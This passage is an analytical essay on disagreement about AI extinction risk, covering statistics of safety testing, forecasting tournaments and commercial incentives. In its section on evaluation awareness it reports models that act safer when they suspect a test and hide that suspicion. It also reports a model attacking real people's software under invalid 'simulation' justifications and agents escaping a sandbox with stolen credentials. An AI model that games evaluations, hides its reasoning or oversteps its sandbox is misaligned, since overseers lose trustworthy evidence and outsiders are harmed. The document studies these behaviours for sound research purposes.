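If a missed danger would do 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, delay is worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds 5%. If it would do 99 times as much harm, the threshold is 1%. Two people who agree that a model has a 3% chance of being unsafe could therefore disagree about releasing it. This calculation favors delay because it assumes that delay removes the danger. A company that waits six months and learns nothing has suffered the harm of delay and may still face the harm of an unsafe model.

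False alarms can also make later warnings less effective. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It released the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The delay itself did little harm, but critics still cite it when a company calls a new model dangerous.

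Waiting for evidence is much safer if small disasters are likely to come before large ones. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagreed about whether they would. Some expected smaller AI accidents to prompt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Both optimists and pessimists thought that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. The median expert thought that if AI caused a major accident by 2050, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035. A person who expects superintelligence before 2035 can't count on such an accident coming first as a warning.

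Some developers have accepted part of the burden of proof. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues for the safety of its models through a series of claims, such as that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that no one has noticed, and lists ways the argument could be wrong. But a company that has to prove safety should also say in advance what result would count as failure. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological risk, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what result would have.

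The results he was discussing could either reassure or worry readers. Teams of participants used the model to plan difficult biology projects, and no plan scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Yet 13 of the 16 people working on one scenario, about viruses that infect bacteria, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Without a cutoff fixed beforehand, readers can emphasise whichever number fits their view of which side must prove its case.

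### What 10,000 clean tests show

A long run of successful tests can rule out common failures but not rare ones. As with ordinary use, a model with failure rate p gets through n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000. If people then use the model a million times a day, the test results are still compatible with as many as 300 failures a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, a developer would need about three million clean tests.

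A developer can fairly point out that 3/n is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. The true rate might be zero, and someone who warns that the model "could fail 300 times a day" has found no evidence that it fails at all. But the developer would be wrong to say that the tests had shown the model to be safe. The limit also holds only if the tests resemble real use, which they won't if attackers choose the requests or the model behaves differently during tests.

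The rule is even less reassuring about catastrophes. Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years without causing one. If each year counted as an independent test, the exact version of the calculation (1 − 0.05^(1/4)) would rule out only an annual chance of catastrophe above 53%. Hardly anyone believes the chance is near that level, but the four years without a catastrophe are not enough to justify believing it is much lower.

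### What a pass shows

A test result also has to be combined with what people believed beforehand. Bayes' theorem gives the method. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being unsafe before a test, and that safe models pass 99% of the time. If unsafe models pass 20% of the time, then the chance that a model which passed is unsafe is

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 0.022,

or about 2%. If unsafe models pass 90% of the time, replacing 0.20 with 0.90 gives 0.092, or about 9%. The model has passed the same test in both cases, but in the second the pass has told us almost nothing.

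| Chance that the model is unsafe before the test | After a pass, if unsafe models pass 20% of the time | After a pass, if unsafe models pass 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 17% | 48% |

Someone who considers a 5% risk acceptable and starts with an estimate of 10% should approve the model after it passes the better test, but not after it passes the worse one. Someone with the same threshold who starts at 50% shouldn't approve it after either. Passing a good test lowers everyone's estimate, but a worried researcher and a relaxed developer can both update correctly on a single pass and still disagree.

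A failure is still informative even when a pass isn't. On the worse test, unsafe models fail 10% of the time and safe ones 1%, so a failure would raise the estimated probability that a model is unsafe from 10% to 53%. A failure on the better test would raise it to 90%.

Repeating a weak test helps only if each attempt gives an unsafe model a new chance to fail. Ten independent passes on the worse test would reduce the 10% estimate to about 4%. But if the model passes because it recognises that kind of test, it will probably recognise the other nine, and ten passes would provide little more evidence than one.

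### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, matters to this calculation because an unsafe model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. That could raise its pass rate from, say, 20% to 90%, while a safe model's pass rate would stay the same. The company would see more passes, but each would be weaker evidence that the model is safe.

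The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, published its latest findings in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of the rounds of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. This figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, not the pass rate that Bayes' theorem requires. A model that wonders whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, and even if it does, it may not change its behaviour. But evaluators can't assume that the model mistook this test for ordinary use.

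Models don't always disclose that they recognize an evaluation. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes earlier AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. A company that only read what its models wrote could have concluded that they were recognizing evaluations less often, when recognition had increased.

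Anthropic therefore also examines the activity inside its models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, discusses an automated audit of Mythos 5.2 in which internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can work out how far to discount the results.

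Experiments that change what a model believes about its situation come closer to an answer. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers increased it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on Fable 5.2, the version of Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it, but in 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence made almost no difference (57% without it and 53% with it).

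A single attempt would have a 66% chance of missing Fable 5.2's tendency to cheat, rising to 93% with the added sentence. These numbers may not apply to other tests, because the experiment used one unusual task and peralice had picked the sentence as the most telling of the changes tried in an earlier experiment.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was meant to measure substantially improved the results when the description was correct and substantially worsened them when it was wrong. The models that most often stated a wrong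 guess about the test's purpose had the largest gap between tests and real use.

These results don't necessarily conflict. A model that knows what its examiners want can give it to them, while one that guesses wrong may do badly for reasons that have little to do with safety. Evaluation awareness can make a model look better or worse than it is, so a safety researcher who assumes that every aware model is hiding something goes beyond the evidence. However, when a safe model looks dangerous, the usual result is a delay for the company, which may be much less serious than the harm to other people when a dangerous model looks safe.

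Bad behaviour in a test deserves attention even when the model thinks nothing is real. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had no part in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often used invalid justifications to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

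Both sides now accept that evaluation awareness undermines the evidence that evaluations provide. Apollo Research (2026) argues that it will also become harder to detect, because more capable models should be better at concealing it. Anthropic's report lists, among the limitations of its safety case, the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes. The two sides still disagree about how much evidence a passed evaluation provides, which depends on how often unsafe models pass. Measuring that rate directly requires models known to be unsafe in the relevant way. Researchers can train some deliberately, but these may not resemble a model that became unsafe by accident.

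### Forecasters who argued for months

If thin evidence were the only obstacle to agreement, people's estimates should move closer together after they share what they know. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people, roughly half superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the organisers hoped that team competition and cash prizes would lead the two groups to agree on good predictions. Participants first forecast alone, then debated within their own group, and later joined mixed teams.

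*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that superforecasters and experts barely converged after exchanging millions of words over several months, and that they disagreed most about AI. After the debate, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38%, and the AI experts put it at 3%. Karger and colleagues were puzzled that the groups had moved each other so little, since the tournament paid people to persuade each other.

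Perhaps the participants had too many subjects to discuss, or didn't understand one another's arguments. In 2023 Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the institute ran a smaller study on AI, published in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were concerned about AI, all experts in AI or existential risk, and the other eleven were sceptics, mostly superforecasters. They considered whether AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100.

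Over eight weeks of reading and discussion, the concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The two estimates still differed by a factor of more than 160. Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign that misunderstanding caused the disagreement, because each side could explain the other's arguments. The two groups also expected broadly similar things to happen by 2030.

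Most of the disagreement concerned later decades and general views of how the world works. The sceptics expected change to be slower and people to adapt to it, and many regarded human extinction as an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence. The concerned group thought that building something more capable than people was dangerous unless somebody could show otherwise. The groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. Many of the sceptics evidently considered AI dangerous but doubted that it would end civilisation this century.

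The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether, before 2030, independent evaluators would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap between the two sides. That figure averages over both possible answers, so a clear yes could have a larger effect, but neither side expected any single discovery before 2030 to settle the argument.

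In 2025 the institute scored the tournament's short-term forecasts. In 2022 the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. Both groups had expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. By Bayes' theorem, someone who had trusted the two groups equally should, on this result alone, favour the experts by nearly four to one (8.6 ÷ 2.3).

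That advantage applies to forecasts of what AI can do. It would carry over to extinction risk only if the sceptics' low estimates depended on slow progress, but Rosenberg's participants disagreed about the risk despite having similar expectations up to 2030. The institute also found no clear relationship between individuals' short-term accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. Neither group has yet earned more trust than the other on extinction risk.

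### Whether a probability of extinction means anything

Some critics conclude that nobody should use these numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor made the fullest case in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They pointed out that there are no past cases to draw on and no theory from which to calculate the odds. They also questioned whether a good forecasting record is a reason to trust someone's estimate of extinction risk. Superforecasters earned their reputations by predicting elections, wars and economic statistics, and success with those questions doesn't show that they can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

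Testing how well someone estimates small risks would take a great many cases. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 0.1%. The chance that at least one disaster happens is 95% if the first forecaster is right and 26% if the second is, so 300 forecasts might begin to show which of them is more accurate. Nobody has 300 comparable cases for AI, and no forecaster could learn from a case of human extinction because none would survive it.

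Forecasts of catastrophe are hard to check even when they cover only a few years. The institute's 2026 panel gave AI a 0.08% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress is slow, and 1% if it is rapid. If no such catastrophe happens by then, a forecaster who said 0.08% and one who said 1% will both look right. Many researchers who answer surveys may also have no probability in mind until someone asks for one.

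The usual reply is that people who refuse to give a number still have to act, and their actions imply a range. A company that releases a model while accepting that a disaster would be 99 times as bad as a delay is behaving as though the risk is below 1%. Stating the number lets other people challenge the assumption. Estimates can also be useful without being precise. If a precaution is worth taking at any risk above 0.1%, it is justified whether the superforecasters' 0.38% or the experts' 3% is right.

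This reply is weaker when the possible error is larger than the gap between the groups. If the true risk might be one in a million, an estimate of 0.38% could lead to a lot of wasted spending, and averaging more people's opinions wouldn't correct a mistake they share. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that a government restricting what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a forecaster's unexplained judgement doesn't provide any.

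Their objection is strongest against burdensome restrictions that depend on a particular estimate. It is much weaker against another month of testing before a release, which might be worthwhile at a risk of 0.1% and would also produce evidence. A worldwide ban on training larger models would need a far stronger case, and people who put the chance of extinction at 20% will continue to disagree with people who put it at 0.12% about whether that case exists.

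## How commercial incentives act on judgement, speech and decisions

When evidence is thin, people's interests have more influence on how they interpret it. A commercial incentive can change what AI developers believe about risk, or it can change what they say or do without changing what they believe. Imagine an engineer who joins an AI company thinking the chance of catastrophe is 10%. After three years of watching her shares rise, she might sincerely think it is 2%. She might still think 10% but tell a journalist that the problems look manageable. Or she might say 10% to anyone who asks and keep training larger models.

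### Plaintiffs and defendants who read the same papers

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so that it favours a conclusion one has a stake in, and it can happen without anyone inventing facts. A manager might spend an afternoon looking for flaws in a test that would delay a product, and five minutes reading a test that would clear it. Even if every flaw the manager found were genuine, the conclusion would still be biased, because nobody looked as hard at the reassuring test.

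Working professionals are poor subjects for studying whether incentives change beliefs, because they choose their jobs. A lawyer may believe in a client's case because she is paid to argue it, or she may have taken the case because it looked strong. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to sides.

*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes an experiment published in 1995. Two people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each guessed how much a judge had awarded on the same evidence ($30,560), and earned a bonus for coming within $5,000. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and both paid legal fees for every five minutes that passed without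 an agreement.

Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the papers, and others only after reading them and making their guesses. Among pairs who knew their sides from the start, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of the other pairs. Both groups had the same facts, so knowing their side must have changed how people read those facts. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information.

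The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* and again found fewer settlements among people who knew their side first, but the difference was much smaller. They considered the replication successful, although one of their statistical analyses favoured the hypothesis of no effect.

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) tested a way to reduce this bias. In their earlier experiments, plaintiffs' guesses had averaged almost twice the defendants', and warning people about the bias had made no difference. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but thought that they themselves were not. So the team asked half of a new group of 98 business students to write down the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The average gap between the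 two sides' guesses was $4,676 among pairs who did this and $21,783 among the others. Of the pairs who listed weaknesses, 4% failed to settle, compared with 35% of the rest.

### Auditors and advisers

In one experiment, professional auditors approved a company's accounts more often when they imagined working for that company, though professionals may be harder to sway than students in mock lawsuits. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at a large American accounting firm five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half of the auditors imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined working for a potential investor in it. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

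Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time, so this result is only suggestive. The auditors also had unusual reasons to be strict. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was headed "Auditor independence and bias". But nobody was paying them to favour either side, and they would not have to defend their answers.

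The team's second experiment measured what advisers believed separately from what they said. The team put 112 people into groups of four to negotiate the sale of a fictional company, with one adviser for the buyer and another for the seller. The advisers first gave advice that both the buyer and the seller could read. Each adviser then wrote a valuation that only the experimenters saw, and earned extra money if it was close to the $14 million set by a panel of eight professors.

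| Adviser worked for | Public advice: least the seller should accept | Public advice: most the buyer should pay | Private valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | $9.4m | $12.6m | $9.8m |
| Seller | $16.2m | $20.0m | $17.6m |

The advisers seem to have believed what they told their clients. If they had been exaggerating for their clients' benefit, the gap should have shrunk in private, where accuracy was rewarded, but it was $7.8 million in private and about $7 million in public.

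They also underestimated how much their role had shifted their valuations. The sellers' advisers thought it had raised theirs by about $0.9 million, and the buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Together, these estimates account for only an eighth of the gap. In a third experiment, 57% of advisers bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the panel's, but only 25% were right. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals without their noticing.

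Some advisers received a flat fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some the chance of further work, but the gap between the two sides did not vary significantly with the method of payment. Moore and colleagues conclude that answering to someone with a known preference biased the advisers more than pay did. The experiment is good evidence that people can be biased with no money at stake, but it is weak evidence that money adds nothing, because each combination of side and payment had only about nine advisers. With so few, the method of payment would have had to change the gap by roughly $8 million, which is more than the gap itself, for the experiment to detect the effect reliably.

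### From the laboratory to AI companies

The experiments suggest that AI developers' sincerity is not good evidence that they are unbiased. A company researcher who honestly thinks the risk is small, and would say so in an anonymous survey, could be biased in the same way as the sellers' advisers. The risk of extinction also leaves more room for interpretation than the value of a company.

The same reasoning applies to safety researchers. People whose job is to find dangers answer to managers, colleagues or donors who expect them to find some, and if the role itself causes the bias, a modest salary doesn't prevent it. A safety researcher at a frontier company has two roles that push their judgement in opposite directions. The experiments don't show which influence would be stronger, because every participant had only one client.

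These experiments also cannot show how large the bias is among AI staff. The sellers' advisers gave valuations about 1.8 times as high as the buyers' advisers did, but there is no particular reason to expect the same ratio among AI staff. Participants spent about an hour in their roles, while AI staff spend years in theirs, which could make the bias larger. AI researchers also have reputations to protect and colleagues who can challenge them, which could make it smaller. If the ratio did carry over, it would turn an extinction-risk estimate of 5% into 9%, well short of the 25% median among attendees of the 2026 safety summit.

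A closer test would assign AI researchers at random to argue for releasing or delaying a model, then pay them for accurate private predictions of how the model performs in later tests. This design would work only for risks measurable within a few years.

One piece of evidence suggests that self-serving bias isn't the main cause of disagreement about extinction risk. In the bargaining experiment, the two sides closed most of the gap between them after spending a few minutes listing the weaknesses of their own case. In Rosenberg's study, the sceptics and the concerned experts closed little of their gap after eight weeks of reading and discussion. Reading an opponent's arguments differs somewhat from listing the weaknesses of one's own, and few of Rosenberg's participants had a commercial stake. But if they had disagreed mainly because they neglected the other side's evidence, the gap should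 have narrowed more.

### Pay in shares and promises of silence

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares, which employees earn over several years. Until a company lists on a stock exchange, staff can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. Much of an employee's wealth can therefore depend on the company's success and on its willingness to let them sell.

An employer's goodwill probably affects what employees say more than the share price does. Suppose an employee owns $4 million of shares and is due to receive another $2 million. A public warning that lowered the company's value by 0.1% would cost the employee $4,000 on the shares already owned. A 2% chance of being dismissed for the warning before the remaining shares arrived would add an expected loss of $40,000. These figures are invented, but few employees can move their company's share price much,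 while a manager can easily dismiss them.

Some staff insist they would gladly give up the money. In a September 2026 post collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would still do it when Anthropic's planned stock-market listing brings in billions. The question is fair, but Thomas can mean what he wrote and still keep his shares, because destroying them would not make humanity 1% safer.

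In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed, and those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left because he doubted that the company would act responsibly, and he refused to sign. He said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

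Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that he had not known about the threat to do so. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained such provisions. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares, and it released them from the promise unless the promise was mutual. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts.

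The threat behind OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements could silence departing staff even if the company never carried it out. The silence of people who left before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they were satisfied, and comparing public statements from that period would make company staff look less worried than they were. The agreements can't explain answers to confidential surveys, though, and in the 2023 survey by Grace's team, the median probability of extinction was the same for company and university researchers.

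### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026, a dispute arose at OpenAI over what staff may tell outside evaluators. In July the company had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August.

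On 1 October, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) carried OpenAI's first account of dismissing Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable by people.

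Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that it had dismissed them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but did not describe the violations in detail. Korbak said the company had told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety before its near-term corporate interests. In their letter, they wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also denied being the source of a leak to the press.

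Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. Both accounts may be true, since a researcher could break a confidentiality rule by giving an evaluator information the evaluator needed. If so, the disagreement is about who decides what an outside evaluator may see. OpenAI has legitimate reasons for such rules, because details of how its agents broke into another company's servers could help criminals as well as competitors.

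How the dismissals affect other staff depends on why those staff think they happened, whatever the real reason was. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal last month can now lead to sudden dismissal, everyone at OpenAI must guess "where the line is". A vague rule can deter more speech than a strict one, because cautious people who are unsure what is forbidden also avoid saying things that are allowed. However, the only evidence so far that colleagues have become afraid comes from the three people who lost their jobs.

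According to the same letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, about a third of all signatories. OpenAI endorsed the statement and let hundreds of its staff warn publicly about losing control of AI. The incentives on speech seem to depend on how specific a warning is. An employee can discuss superintelligence without revealing anything confidential, but can't describe a fault in an unreleased model as freely. We should therefore expect company staff to be fairly open about extinction risk and much more guarded about risks from specific models, where their inside knowledge would be most useful.

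### Why a company that fears AI may still race

A company's leaders may keep building AI even if they think it might kill everyone, and a simple model shows why. Many critics are therefore wrong to treat a company's conduct as proof of what its leaders believe.

Suppose companies A and B can each slow down or race. If both make the same choice, each earns 10. If only one races, it earns 18 and the other earns 2. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if both slow down, 15% if one races and 20% if both race. Each company's leaders count a catastrophe as a loss of 50, so their expected payoff is the company's earnings minus 50 times the chance of catastrophe.

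| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 7.5, B gets 7.5 | A gets −5.5, B gets 10.5 |
| A races | A gets 10.5, B gets −5.5 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B slows down, A does better by racing (10.5 against 7.5). If B races, A still does better by racing (0 against −5.5). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 0, although they could have had 7.5 each if both had slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies' leaders know that racing together brings a 20% chance of catastrophe.

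The outcome depends on how bad the leaders think a catastrophe would be. Let G be what a company gains by racing, ΔP the amount by which its own racing raises the chance of catastrophe, and L the loss it attaches to a catastrophe. Racing pays when

G > ΔP × L.

In the table, G is always 8, while ΔP is 10 percentage points if the other company slows down and 5 if it races. If L is below 80, racing is better whatever the other company does. If L is between 80 and 160, each company prefers to do whatever the other does. Companies in this range need only reliable assurance that the other will slow down, whereas companies with a lower L would need penalties to stop them from cheating on an agreement to slow down. If L is above 160, slowing down is better even if the other company races.

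Human extinction is surely a larger loss than a company's profits, but leaders can still justify not slowing down alone by believing that their own company adds very little to the risk. If many rivals are racing and one more adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, L would have to exceed 8,000 for that company to slow down. Leaders who think their company is more careful than its rivals may even believe that their racing makes catastrophe less likely, which would make ΔP negative.

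That belief is convenient, and it can't be true of every company that holds it. Motivated reasoning may affect decisions most here. An executive can publicly state a high estimate of extinction risk and still race because of a flatteringly low estimate of what their own company adds to it. Geoffrey Irving's complaint that companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another amounts to saying that they underestimate ΔP.

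One would expect executives who think they are in this position to call for a slowdown, as several did in autumn 2026. Dario Amodei called for one in September, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then proposed laws that would let the government block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor, but he opposed a general pause. A delay that binds every company reduces G, because no company gains on the others during the wait.

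But calling for an agreement commits a company to little if nobody expects one, so an executive who wanted to appear responsible without slowing down could have made the same call. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thought an agreement could be harder to achieve than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that President Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing extinction and worried instead about losing to China, which he put about a year behind the United States.

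Racing is weak evidence of what executives believe, since a leader who put the risk at zero and one who put it at 20% might both race. A call for a slowdown is somewhat better evidence. The strongest evidence would be a costly act that rivals did not match, such as holding back a profitable model for months.

### When warnings are good for business

So far the incentives have favoured playing risk down, but a company can also profit from alarm. A warning that AI may soon be powerful enough to end civilisation implies that the company building it has an extraordinary product. The danger needn't put investors off, because human extinction would make every other investment worthless too.

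A warning that AI could kill everyone can raise an AI company's value to an investor who believes it. Suppose an investor thinks a company would be worth $1 trillion if AI remains an ordinary technology, and $10 trillion if it becomes superintelligent and stays under control. At first the investor gives superintelligence a 10% chance and ignores extinction, so the company's expected value is $1.9 trillion. After hearing a warning, the investor decides that superintelligence has a 20% chance, and that it would kill everyone in a tenth of cases. The expected value rises to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 10, or $2.6 trillion.

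Warnings can also win support for rules that burden rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it and uses them to its advantage. A $10 million annual audit would cost 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but 20% for a start-up with sales of $50 million.

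The charge is strongest against rules that apply to every developer. A rule that covers only frontier companies mainly burdens the firms asking for it and exempts most start-ups. It could still protect the current leaders from a rival about to join them, or from companies that release open-weight models and would find it harder to comply.

Some people can support a law out of self-interest while others support it out of sincere conviction. The economist Bruce Yandle made this point in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), using the example of American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they removed their legal competition for the day. The bootleggers' profits didn't make the Baptists insincere or settle whether the laws were good.

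Marketing explains some warnings better than others. A company that announces its model is too good at hacking for general release is also praising the model. Hubinger's admission that his company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence seems unlikely to help sell Claude, though it does imply that superintelligence is coming. Marketing also does not easily explain the fears that staff described in anonymous interviews, or those that Altman and Musk expressed before they had AI companies. Marketing may better explain why companies allow and sometimes repeat such warnings than why their staff are afraid.

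### The incentives of safety organisations

Organisations that study AI risk depend on people who think the risk is serious. A nonprofit that concluded the danger was negligible would have trouble raising money, and its staff would lose their salaries and the purpose of their work. Donors also choose which researchers to support, so organisations with alarming conclusions may grow faster even if nobody exaggerates.

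AI safety research relies on a few donors. One of the largest is Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. When the field's main funders hold similar views, a researcher who disagrees with them has few other places to apply for funding.

The sums in AI safety research are tiny compared with those in the AI industry, and many safety researchers could earn far more by working on products, so greed is unlikely to explain their concern. But in the experiment by Moore's team, advisers paid a flat fee favoured their clients even though they had nothing to gain from it. Loyalty to worried colleagues could bias a safety researcher in much the same way.

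Safety funding isn't always separate from commercial money. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype and has funded AI safety nonprofits for years, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also took part. Anyone who ranks organisations by their independence from commercial interests has to decide where to place a nonprofit whose donor owns shares in a frontier AI company.

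### Industry money in university research

Universities are less independent of the technology industry than the label "academic" suggests. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) searched public records for the funding of computer scientists at four leading North American universities. More than half of the permanent or tenure-track academics whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. A small grant from ten years ago counted the same as a large current one, so the figure measures how common the ties are, not how strong. It also can't show whether the money changed anyone's conclusions.

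Control over research tools may matter more than grants. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. The share of new AI PhD graduates who went into industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Academics who want to study the most capable models must increasingly ask a company for access, and may hesitate to publish something that would make them lose it.

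Industry can also influence research by choosing what to study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Even if every paper were accurate, the public would know less about the harms that companies chose not to study. But alignment is the problem that people worried about extinction most want solved, so in this case industry money has not simply steered researchers away from the gravest risks.

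These ties complicate the surveys that compare companies with universities. Suppose a fraction f of academics have industry funding and answer exactly as company researchers do. The difference a survey finds between the average answers of the two sectors is then

measured gap = (1 − f) × true gap,

where the true gap is between company researchers and academics without industry money. If f is one half, the survey will find half of the true gap. The obvious remedy is to ask academics who pays for their research and compare their answers.

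### Whether a motive discredits a belief

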